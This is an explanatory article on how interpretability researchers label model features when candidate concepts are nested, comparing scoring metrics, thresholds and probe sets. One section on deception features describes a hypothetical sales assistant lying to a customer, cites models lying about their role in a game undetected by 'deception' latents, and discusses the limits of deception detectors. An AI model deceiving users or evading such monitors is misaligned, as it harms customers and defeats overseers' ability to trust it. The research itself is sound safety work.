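# Which of several nested concepts a learned model feature stands for

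## Features, labels and nested concepts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks. When a network processes an image or a sentence, it calculates many intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces a result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the field as an attempt to explain how a model arrives at its behaviour, whereas other methods record only the model's inputs and outputs.

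Much of this work consists of naming activations after human concepts. A researcher who notices that an activation rises whenever a photograph shows a dog may label it "dog". But every dog is also a mammal and an animal, so the activation also rises whenever one of these photographs shows a mammal or an animal. The recordings may fit all three labels equally well, in which case they give no reason to choose "dog" over the other two.

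### Neurons, directions and latents

A feature is a scalar (a single number) that arises inside a network for each input and that researchers try to interpret. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses an equally broad definition, in which any scalar function of the network's inputs can be a "unit" to be explained. Its examples include single neurons, directions and the entries of sparse autoencoders.

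A neuron, the simplest of these, is one of the numbers a layer of the network passes on. Researchers commonly count it as active when its value is positive.

A direction combines many neurons. A layer of d neurons produces d numbers for each input, called activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a d-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space is a list of d weights. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives one number, which is large when the point lies far along the direction. To find a direction for a given concept, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns the weights from examples with and without the concept. The researcher chooses the concept, but the examples may not determine how broad it is. If every training picture shows either a dog or an empty room, the direction could stand for "dog" or "animal".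 Barez and colleagues report good support for the view that some concepts correspond to directions, but substantial evidence against the view that all do.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the result as

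x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a fixed direction in activation space, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction in x. The directions form a dictionary, and each entry of it is a latent. Training penalises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, and also the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero.

Bricken and colleagues rewrote the 512 neurons of a small one-layer language model as 4,096 latents in their main run and 131,072 in their largest. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers choose the dictionary's size, which affects how broad the latents are. A larger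 dictionary may replace one broad latent with several narrower ones (splitting), and a latent for a wide concept may fail to fire where a narrower one fires instead (absorption). Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks really consist of such features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they saw the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features are more than an artefact of one model.

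Researchers use the word "feature" in several ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and components of circuits (subnetworks that carry out a task) among its meanings, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. A philosopher's essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, notes that researchers also confusingly apply the word both to something inside the model, such as a neuron that detects curves, and to something in the world, such as a curve. The essay calls the internal state the vehicle and what that state represents the content. In these terms, a feature is a vehicle, and "dog" is one candidate for its content. Barez and colleagues define a feature in relation to a particular concept. The feature's activation must predict the presence of that concept and have a causal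 effect on the behaviour that goes with it. To apply this definition, somebody must already have picked the concept.

A single photograph of a dog is an instance of "dog", "mammal" and "animal" at once. This nesting is a different problem from polysemanticity, in which one feature responds to several unrelated concepts. For example, Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in an image model that fires on cat faces and on the fronts of cars, which are separate groups of pictures.

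### From activations to a label

To label a feature, researchers first run the network on a set of inputs, called the probe set, and record the feature's activation on each. The inputs whose activations exceed a chosen threshold form the activation set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at zero in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, so any positive activation counts. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the other common practice, counting only a top percentage of activations.

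Next, researchers collect the inputs with the highest values and look for what they have in common. Their answer is the label, which is a human concept or a short description. People used to do this by eye, but an SAE can have millions of latents, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* gives this as the reason for using language models instead. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the approach that later work followed in 2023, using GPT-4 to both write and score the descriptions. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain the scoring in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. A language model, called the simulator, reads a description and a passage of text and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded values. Only about 1,000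 of the 307,200 neurons in the 2023 study had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. Feldhus and Kopf add that language models often write descriptions that are too broad.

The simulator's correlation is an example of a fit score, which measures how well a concept matches the feature's activations on the probe set.

Some methods take the label from a fixed vocabulary. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) compares images that activate a neuron with images that do not, and searches an ontology for an expression that separates the two sets. An ontology arranges concepts in a hierarchy, so the candidate labels include nested concepts.

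The threshold alone can change which label fits. Templeton and colleagues found that one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet has its highest values almost only on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but is also weakly active on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. Its activation set fits "Golden Gate Bridge" at a high threshold and something closer to "landmark" at a low one. Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the weaker activations. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is present, or the latent may respond fully to central examples and faintly to related ideas. The autoencoder may also separate neighbouring features badly, or their label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low values. They give more weight to strong activations because these have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

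### Nested concepts in 1,000 images

The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to. Two concepts are nested when the extension of one lies inside the extension of the other. For example, "dog" is nested inside "mammal", and "mammal" inside "animal". The wider concept is the parent and the narrower one is the child.

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as nothing more than the set of things it applies to (its extension), a position that philosophers call class nominalism. They do so because researchers use examples to find and check labels, and so in practice compare one set of examples with another. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics in which a concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share. Adding attributes still doesn't separate two concepts that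 cover the same objects in the data. If every mammal in the data is a dog, then the dogs and the mammals are the same objects with the same shared attributes, so the analysis yields a single formal concept for both.

Suppose a probe set contains 1,000 images, of which 100 show dogs, 200 show other mammals, 300 show non-mammal animals and 400 show no animal. One feature is active on all the dog images and no others.

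| Label | Images in its extension | Feature active | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| mammal | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| animal | 600 | 100 | 500 |

Here "dog" matches the activation set exactly, so anyone who compares the full sets will choose it. Nested concepts match equally well only in special circumstances, and each of these calls for a different response.

The concepts may coincide on the probe set. Without the 500 images of other mammals and other animals, the set contains only 100 pictures of dogs and 400 without an animal, so all three labels apply to the same 100 images. Any score that depends only on which images fall under a label must then be the same for all three. The remedy is a better probe set. Adding a few pictures of cats would distinguish "dog" from the other two labels, but not "mammal" from "animal".

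The concepts may also coincide on every input that the model will meet. If a network sorts pictures from a camera in a dog kennel where no other animal ever appears, more footage from the kennel will never separate "dog" from "mammal". The two labels lead to the same predictions in the kennel, but to different ones if the network is moved to a farm. To find out in advance which label fits, a researcher has to test the network on pictures from outside the kennel. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar distinction formally, measuring the agreement between a concept and an activation set both on the domain of the data and on the whole space of possible activation vectors. They point out that even when the match on the data is perfect, the feature could also be active in large regions outside the data.

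Finally, the concepts may differ in extension but tie on the chosen score. Suppose a rater sees only those of the full 1,000 images on which the feature is active, and reports what share of them shows the concept. The share is 100 out of 100 for "dog", for "mammal" and for "animal", because the score ignores the 500 images of other mammals and other animals on which the feature is inactive. Those images are evidence in favour of "dog", and a different score could use them without any new data.

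### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Candidate labels are underdetermined when the evidence so far cannot distinguish between them, though further evidence might. Templeton and colleagues studied a latent that fired on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. From that example alone, the label could have been typos in Python, typos in code, typos of any kind, or errors in code. The latent also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on the same misspelling in English prose, so it did not cover typos in general. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, which are not typos. They settled on "a broad variety of errors in code". They noted that they had not shown the latent to cover every kind of error, and they suspected that other latents represented other kinds, so the label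 may still be wider than the feature.

Indeterminacy is a stronger condition, under which no fact, known or unknown, decides between the labels. On the reduced probe set of 100 pictures of dogs and 400 pictures without an animal, the choice between "dog" and "mammal" is open, but nothing yet suggests that it is indeterminate. Testing the feature on one picture of a cat can show that it is not. If the feature fires, that is evidence against "dog", and if it doesn't, that is evidence against "mammal". Either result may lead to new candidates, such as "canine" or "pet". The best candidate may have no name, since Barez and colleagues stress that the concepts in a network need not match categories that people can readily put into words.

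No single observation can establish indeterminacy, although one like the cat can refute it. To establish it, a researcher would need to know the feature's value on every possible input and how every change to that value affects the rest of the network, and would have to find that two labels still fit equally well. For example, a feature might fire strongly on dogs and at half strength on wolves, so that "dog" and "canine" each miss the complete record by the same amount. The underdetermination would then have become indeterminacy, provided that activations and their effects are the only facts that determine what the feature stands for. Some theories of content deny this, for instance because they also count the feature's history. On such a theory, one of the two labels could be correct even though no recording favours it.

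### Deception and fiction about deception

The label may matter little for a feature that responds to dogs, but it matters when researchers hope to use a feature as a warning signal. A latent's strongest examples might be passages from novels and film scripts in which one character deceives another. Both "deception" and the narrower label "fiction about deception" fit these passages. The labels lead to different predictions when a language model working as a sales assistant tells a customer something false about a product to close a sale. If the latent stands for deception, it should fire, and researchers could build an alarm on it. But if it stands for fiction about deception, it should not fire, and its inactivity would be no evidence that the model is honest. If a user asks the same model for a spy story, the latent should fire under either label, although nobody is deceiving anyone.

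Templeton and colleagues found several latents of this sort, including one for biding one's time and hiding one's strength, whose top examples read mostly like film dialogue about revenge. They warned against concluding much from the existence of such latents, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying differ. Labels in use today vary in whether they describe a behavior in general or the model's own behavior. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) groups latents labeled "Acts of deception and dishonesty" with latents labeled "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". In small, preliminary trials reported in *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked latents that had automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and found that most stayed inactive while models lied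 about their role in a game. This would be expected if the labels were too broad, but also if the lying relied on other parts of the network.

The obvious test is to record the latent's activation on real cases of deception outside fiction. The corresponding step for dogs is easy, because anyone can tell whether a picture shows a cat. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the necessary examples of deception do not yet exist. Researchers often try to obtain them by placing a model in an invented scenario that encourages it to deceive, but it is then unclear whether the model is trying to produce a false belief or playing a deceptive character. Deciding between these requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, which Smith and colleagues consider difficult at best and "possibly underdetermined" at worst. Since they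 contrast the worst case with difficulty, they seem to mean something close to indeterminacy. If so, it is uncertain how to classify the test inputs as well as the feature, and a researcher could record the latent's activation on every input without knowing which recordings support which label.

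## Scoring a label against recorded activations

Pictures of animals are easy to label, unlike cases of deception, so a researcher can score each candidate concept against the recorded activations and keep the highest-scoring one. But researchers use many kinds of score, and for nested concepts the highest-scoring label often depends on which kind they use.

### The formulas

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that scoring methods from 19 studies compare the same two lists of numbers, though the methods look different. One list contains the feature's activation on each input in the probe set. The other contains the probability that the concept is present in each input, which is 1 or 0 if the dataset has definite labels. Many scores also require a threshold for the activations, so that each input falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the feature is active and whether the concept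 is present.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Feature silent | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Under these names, the concept is the prediction and the feature's activity is the truth. If a feature is inactive on a picture of a cat, that picture is a false positive for the label "mammal", because the label wrongly predicts activity. Oikarinen and colleagues call this convention arbitrary. In a 2015 study of image models, Zhou and others instead treated the feature as a detector of the concept, so their "precision" is called recall below.

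recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Recall is the share of the feature's activating inputs that show the concept. Precision is the share of the concept's inputs that activate the feature. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both show the concept and activate the feature, divided by the number that do at least one of these. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

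Correlation needs no threshold. If aᵢ is the activation on input i, cᵢ is the concept's value there, n is the number of inputs, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each list, then

correlation = (1/n) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐ·σ_c)

Network Dissection, a 2017 method that was perhaps the first to label neurons in image models automatically, used intersection over union (IoU). Its dataset had annotations for each pixel, so the method could compare the part of a picture where a neuron was active with the part that showed a concept. OpenAI's simulation scoring used correlation, with the simulator's predictions in place of concept labels.

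### Too broad and too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the scores with six pictures, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet".

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", since every picture that activates the neuron shows a pet, and every pet is an animal. Precision is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", since the neuron fires on every dog and every cat. Of the three scores, only IoU is perfect for "pet" and no other label.

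But if "pet" were not among the candidates, the best remaining label would depend on the other pictures in the set. With all six pictures, "dog" beats "animal" by 0.67 to 0.5. Removing the monkey and the flamingo would leave the neuron unchanged but raise the IoU of "animal" to 0.75, so "animal" would win.

Suppose replacing a child label with its parent adds p inputs on which the feature is active and q on which it is inactive. The parent then has the higher IoU exactly when p/q is greater than the child's IoU. (Oikarinen and colleagues derive the same inequality for labels added at random.) Going from "dog" to "animal" in the six pictures adds one picture that activates the feature and three that don't, and 1/3 is less than 0.67, so "dog" keeps the higher IoU. If the child's IoU is only 0.1, the parent has the higher IoU when the feature is active on more than one in eleven of the added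 inputs. A feature that matches none of the candidates well can therefore receive a broad label on little evidence.

### Tests with missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which scores can detect a label of the wrong breadth. They took features with a known or presumed concept and corrupted the concept's labels in two ways. The missing-labels test changes each positive label to 0 with a probability of one half, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test gives positive labels to randomly chosen inputs until the concept is about twice as large, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

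They applied the tests to 18 scores in eight settings, covering object and scene classifiers, models that recognise attributes of birds, and two sizes of the language model GPT-2. Most of the features were output neurons or probes with a known concept. For hidden neurons in two image models, they took the class with the highest IoU as correct, which may favour IoU. They put all scores on a common scale, counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.001, and required a fall for more than 90% of features on average. They required the same of simulated features that match a concept perfectly. The table gives the share of real features for which each of eleven scores fell.

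| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
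| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which the label and the feature agree. Balanced accuracy is the average of two such shares, one for inputs where the feature is active and one for inputs where it is silent. AUC is the chance that a random active input has a higher concept value than a random silent one, with ties counting half. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines precision and recall over every cut-off on the concept's value. Cosine similarity is correlation computed without subtracting the means.

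In the missing-labels test, precision fell for nearly half the features purely by chance. Removing labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, but it may rise or fall slightly in any single trial.

IoU and F1 did much worse in one setting than their averages suggest. For the output neurons of a scene classifier, both fell for only 57% of features in the missing-labels test, while correlation fell for 99%. This is probably because the threshold left very few active inputs. Suppose a feature counts as active on only 4 of a concept's 100 images, so that the IoU is 0.04. Removing half the labels leaves about 50 labelled images, 2 of them active, and the IoU becomes 2/52, or 0.038. Chance variation can easily hide a change this small. With so few active inputs, IoU behaves almost like precision, and a label half as broad scores about the same.

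Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real concepts instead of random subsets and supersets, using classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meaning. For each of 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, they replaced the correct class with its smallest superclass. IoU fell for 99.8% of the neurons, correlation for 99.6% and recall for none. They also built 400 neurons for superclasses and replaced each correct concept with its largest subclass, which lowered IoU for 91.6% of the neurons and correlation for all of them. They call the results "essentially identical" to those with random labels. The same scores pass in both versions, but balanced accuracy fell for 65% of neurons with real superclasses and for none with random supersets, perhaps because many real superclasses are much more than twice as large as the class.

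In another experiment, they ranked every neuron-label pair by score and measured how consistently the correct pairs came first, where 1 is perfect. Recall achieved 0.999 when the candidates were the 1,000 ImageNet classes. When they added the 400 superclasses and their neurons, recall fell to 0.083, while IoU fell only to 0.876 and correlation to 0.940. A score can therefore work almost perfectly when no candidates are nested and still be almost useless for choosing between nested ones.

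### Rare features

Many of the failures happen because most features are inactive on most inputs. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and a label covers those 100 and another 100, so it is twice as broad as it should be. The label agrees with the feature on all 100 active inputs and on 9,800 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + 9,800/9,900)/2, or 0.995. Its IoU is 100/200, or 0.5. A perfect label would get 1 on both. The next table gives both scores for a common feature and a very rare one, again with labels twice as broad as the feature.

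| Inputs with feature active, of 10,000 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Correlation | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Accuracy and balanced accuracy approach 1 as the feature becomes rarer, because the inputs that have neither the feature nor the concept outnumber the mistakes. IoU leaves these inputs out, and correlation stays well below 1 even though it includes them. Oikarinen and colleagues found that more scores passed on the bird data, where they used only concepts present in at least 5% of pictures, than on ImageNet, where each class makes up 0.1% of the pictures.

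Sparse autoencoder latents often fire even more rarely. Templeton and colleagues' figures for their smallest dictionary imply that the average latent fired on less than 0.03% of tokens. At that frequency, a label twice as broad as the latent would lose less than 0.0002 in balanced accuracy.

### Samples of strong activations

Recall remains common because human raters need to label only the inputs on which the feature is most active, while IoU and correlation also require labels for the rest of the probe set.

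Top-and-random sampling is a compromise in which half the sample consists of strongly activating inputs and half of inputs chosen at random. OpenAI used it for simulation scoring, and Bricken and colleagues used it for SAE latents. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested it with 25 inputs of each kind, correlation no longer passed the extra-labels test. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of inputs, and a label covers these and another 1%. The chance that 25 random inputs include none of the extra 1% is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. In those samples, the broad label and the correct one agree on every input, so they get the same score. Huang and others had earlier found that descriptions with very high scores in OpenAI's study could have fairly low F1 scores, which Oikarinen and colleagues attribute to this bias.

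A researcher can oversample strong activations and correct for this bias afterwards. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimated that having three raters label every image for one pair of a neuron and a description would cost about $600. Instead, they used SigLIP, an image-and-text model, to estimate where the concept occurs, and showed raters more of the images likely to affect the correlation. They weighted each rating by p/q, where p is the image's chance of selection under uniform sampling and q is its chance under their scheme, so an image 50 times as likely to be selected as under uniform sampling counts one fiftieth as much. This method reached a similar error with about one thirtieth as many ratings.

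Generated inputs create the opposite bias. Some methods ask an image generator for pictures of a concept and compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on an existing dataset. They treat the whole dataset as lacking the concept, although some of its pictures may show it, so they use scores that these unlabelled pictures do not lower, such as the difference between the feature's mean activation on the two groups. These scores also do not penalise labels that are too narrow. If a feature fires on all pets, generated pictures of dogs would activate it as strongly as generated pictures of pets, so "dog" could score as well as "pet".

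The method used to write a label can also bias it. According to Oikarinen and colleagues' crowdsourcing study, methods that write descriptions from the strongest activations tend to produce labels too specific to cover the weaker ones. Feldhus and Kopf observe that language models often write descriptions that are too broad. A single label can have both faults. For example, "golden retriever" is too narrow if the feature also activates weakly on other dogs, and too broad if the feature does not activate on golden retrievers seen from behind.

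### How the threshold selects a label

Even a score that passes both tests can select different labels from the same recordings, depending on the threshold for counting the feature as active. Suppose that, in the 1,000 images described earlier, a feature has the value 8 on the 100 dogs, 3 on the 200 other mammals, 1 on the 300 other animals and 0 on the 400 pictures without an animal. A threshold of 5 leaves only the 100 dogs active, a threshold of 2 leaves all 300 mammals, and a threshold of 0.5 leaves all 600 animals.

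| Score | dog | mammal | animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU, threshold 5 | **1.00** | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| IoU, threshold 2 | 0.33 | **1.00** | 0.50 |
| IoU, threshold 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | **1.00** |
| Correlation | **0.89** | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | **0.88** | 0.75 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.55 | 0.84 | **0.89** |

A different label gets a perfect IoU at each threshold. The threshold sets how many images count as active, and IoU can reach 1 only for a concept with exactly that many images. If 100 images are active and 300 show mammals, the IoU of "mammal" cannot exceed 100/300, no matter which images are active.

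A percentile threshold fixes the size of the activation set regardless of the feature's activations. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) gives the top 0.5% as the common choice. In this example, that would leave five images, all of dogs, and "dog" would score highest with an IoU of 0.05. But "dog" would also score highest for a feature with the value 1.01 on dogs and 1.00 on all other animals, even though "animal" fits that feature's activations far better.

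The last three rows of the table use no threshold, and they also disagree. Correlation selects "dog" because it gives a lot of weight to the high values on dogs. If the value on dogs were 4 instead of 8, it would select "mammal", with 0.94 against 0.63 for "dog". Cosine similarity narrowly selects "mammal" even with the value at 8. It also changes when a constant is added to every activation. Oikarinen and colleagues found that adding 1 to the activations of their bird neurons made it match them with very general concepts. Spearman correlation replaces each activation with its rank, so the difference between 1 and 0 matters much more, and it selects "animal". It failed both sanity tests, which is a reason to give its choice less weight. Correlation and cosine similarity both passed, but they select different labels here.

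Adding more pictures of the same kinds, in the same proportions, would not change any of these numbers. A researcher could justify a threshold by how the label will be used. For example, if an alarm goes off when the activation passes 5, the right label is the one that fits activations above 5. Without such a purpose, the scores do not determine whether the label should cover the weaker activations.

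### Several labels for one feature

Some methods avoid this choice by returning more than one concept. In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection with compositional explanations, which are formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". Their method searches for the formula with the highest IoU. With nested concepts, AND and OR add nothing, since "dog OR mammal" covers the same images as "mammal", and "dog AND mammal" covers the same images as "dog". But "mammal AND NOT dog" describes a group of images that neither concept picks out alone.

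A 2023 version by La Rosa and others divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and finds a separate formula for each. For the feature with the values 8, 3 and 1, "dog" fits the highest range perfectly, "mammal AND NOT dog" the middle one and "animal AND NOT mammal" the lowest. Together the three formulas reproduce all the recordings, which no single label in the table does.

However, the search may miss the best formula. There are too many combinations to try them all, so researchers use beam search, which keeps and extends only the few best formulas at each step. A concept that scores poorly alone may be dropped even if it belongs to the best combination. La Rosa and Gilpin's 2026 paper presents a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula of a given length. It reports that 10–40% of earlier beam-search results scored lower than the best formula when the concepts overlapped,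 as nested concepts always do.

The user can also choose how fine the labels should be. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces human annotations with a segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to the most likely concept on a list the user supplies. The user can divide the list into sets, such as one for species and colours and another for parts of the body, and search within one set or across all sets. For one neuron in a bird species classifier, the search across all sets gave the highest IoU, while searches within single sets showed that the neuron's activations also matched particular parts of the birds.

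In the same work, they compared their method with one limited to the fixed vocabulary of an existing segmentation model. The fixed-vocabulary method tended to give the species classifier's neurons labels such as "bird" or "animal". In the highest activation range, these labels covered 67% of the activations on average (recall 0.67), but the neurons were active on only 3% of the area that the labels covered (precision 0.03). The labels from the open list had lower recall (0.19) but higher precision (0.13) and a higher IoU (0.077 against 0.029).

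People who looked at the activations did not consistently prefer the better-fitting labels. La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 participants to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. Participants rated the fixed-vocabulary labels higher for alignment, meaning that the concepts appeared in the activated regions (3.83 against 3.32), but much lower for relevance to the task (2.59 against 4.30). La Rosa and Gilpin say that non-experts find it hard to give the label "bird" a low rating. The alignment question resembles recall, and "bird" is true of almost any region that shows part of a bird.

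An older method, Wang, Lee and Qi's *HINT*, scores every neuron at every level of a hierarchy. For each concept, they trained a classifier on one layer's activations to distinguish image regions that show the concept from other regions. They then measured each neuron's contribution by comparing the classifier's output when the neuron's values were intact with its output when they were random, for many random groups of other neurons. In the image model VGG-19, neuron 445 contributed more than any other to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and it also contributed to "canine". Wang and colleagues concluded that it captures both general and species-specific features. However, a neuron that responded only to canines would also help to recognise the broader groups, since every canine belongs to them. High contributions at several levels therefore don't establish that the neuron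 responds to the broader groups as a whole.

### What a good score settles

A good score can distinguish between nested concepts if the threshold is fixed and some inputs in the probe set fit one concept but not the other. The experiments with WordNet classes indicate that IoU and correlation do this reliably, at least for output neurons each trained to detect one class.

Hidden neurons rarely match a label so well. Oikarinen and colleagues had crowdworkers judge descriptions of 200 neurons from two ImageNet models, and the average correlations for five labelling methods ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. A label with a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Rater error probably explains part of the shortfall, since raters were wrong about 13% of the time in a trial with known classes. If a concept is present in 10 of 1,000 pictures, one rater with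 that error rate would find about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. But even when SigLIP did the rating, the best of the five methods reached only 0.24 and 0.30 on the two models, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. If "dog" scores higher than "mammal" at these levels, both labels still describe the neuron poorly.

The highest-scoring label is also only the best of the available candidates. La Rosa and Gilpin describe a neuron that seemed to respond to shop windows but was labeled "trade name" because the vocabulary contained no closer concept. After they added the missing concepts, the search found an explanation with a higher IoU. The label also depends on the source of the annotations. When they compared explanations based on human annotations with explanations based on their segmentation model, the two shared only 56% of their concepts in the highest activation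 range. They attributed some of the differences to how finely each source categorizes things. For example, one gave "CD player" and the other "video player" for what was probably the same kind of object.

None of these scores can distinguish between concepts that apply to exactly the same examples in the probe set. If the only mammals in the set are dogs, each score will be the same for "dog" and "mammal".

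## Choosing inputs that tell nested concepts apart

"Dog", "mammal" and "animal" get the same result on every score in the reduced probe set because the only animals in it are dogs. To tell the three concepts apart, a researcher needs pictures to which some of these labels apply and others don't.

| New picture | If "dog" is right | If "mammal" is right | If "animal" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | silent | active | active |
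| lizard | silent | silent | active |

Two pictures are enough to choose among these three labels if one of them is correct. But a feature that is active on the cat and inactive on the lizard could also stand for "furry animal" or "animal that people stroke".

### Why examples leave the meaning open

Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that this problem affects the main methods for finding concepts in image models. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes what can be inferred from it, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. The methods require people to specify or recognise a concept through examples, but these are only part of an extension, and many meanings are compatible with the same part.

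The problem takes a different form in each method. Network Dissection picks the best concept from a fixed vocabulary, so Räz applies to it the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best of a limited set of hypotheses may still be false. A person who looks at the pictures directly can propose any concept, but may see a plane where the network detects a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz calls this a version of W. V. Quine's indeterminacy of reference, but it is only underdetermination in the sense used here, because a picture of a shiny tube that is not part of a plane could show which of the two the network detects.

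Another method, feature visualisation, adjusts the pixels of an image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. This removes the need to infer a concept from many examples, but somebody still has to interpret the image. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) gives users more control by training a linear probe on examples of a concept and random counterexamples that they supply. Users can add more examples, but they always have a limited number.

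The first of Räz's two proposed remedies is robustness analysis, checking whether several imperfect methods give the same result. He suggests combining TCAV with feature visualisation because only feature visualisation optimises an image, so the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason. This helps less with nested concepts. If all the examples given to TCAV are dogs and the visualisation also looks like a dog, the results agree, but they fit "dog", "mammal" and "animal".

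His other remedy is to test the methods on synthetic datasets that label intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, as well as the classes the network predicts. The designer of such a dataset decides which concepts occur together, and so could include enough cats and lizards to separate the three labels. Räz thinks finding a principled system for labelling the intermediate concepts is a major challenge.

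### Labels that change with the probe set

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much labels depend on the probe dataset. They used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. Neuron 239, for example, got the label "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

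In other cases, the two labels were nested. Neurons 9 and 181 both received the label "plant" with ADE20k and "potted plant" with Pascal. For neuron 9, "plant" scored 0.082 and "potted plant" 0.194. These scores come from different pictures, so the higher one does not show that the narrower label is better. The datasets also differ in how often a concept appears. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, which matters when choosing between "dog" and "animal".

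Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the model's training data. This is reasonable if the label only has to describe the model's behaviour on similar data. But if a network was trained only on pictures from a dog kennel, such a probe set would not distinguish "dog" from broader concepts such as "animal".

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect in neuron 221 of the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. On questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated this neuron most strongly were about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, they began with the date of a historical event. On sentences from novels, they fitted neither description, and several were about people taking out documents or devices. Someone who had used only one of these datasets could have confidently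 given the neuron a label that the others would not support.

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets. Sets that most activated random directions in activation space had patterns 82% of the time, so finding a pattern is not evidence that a neuron has a special role.

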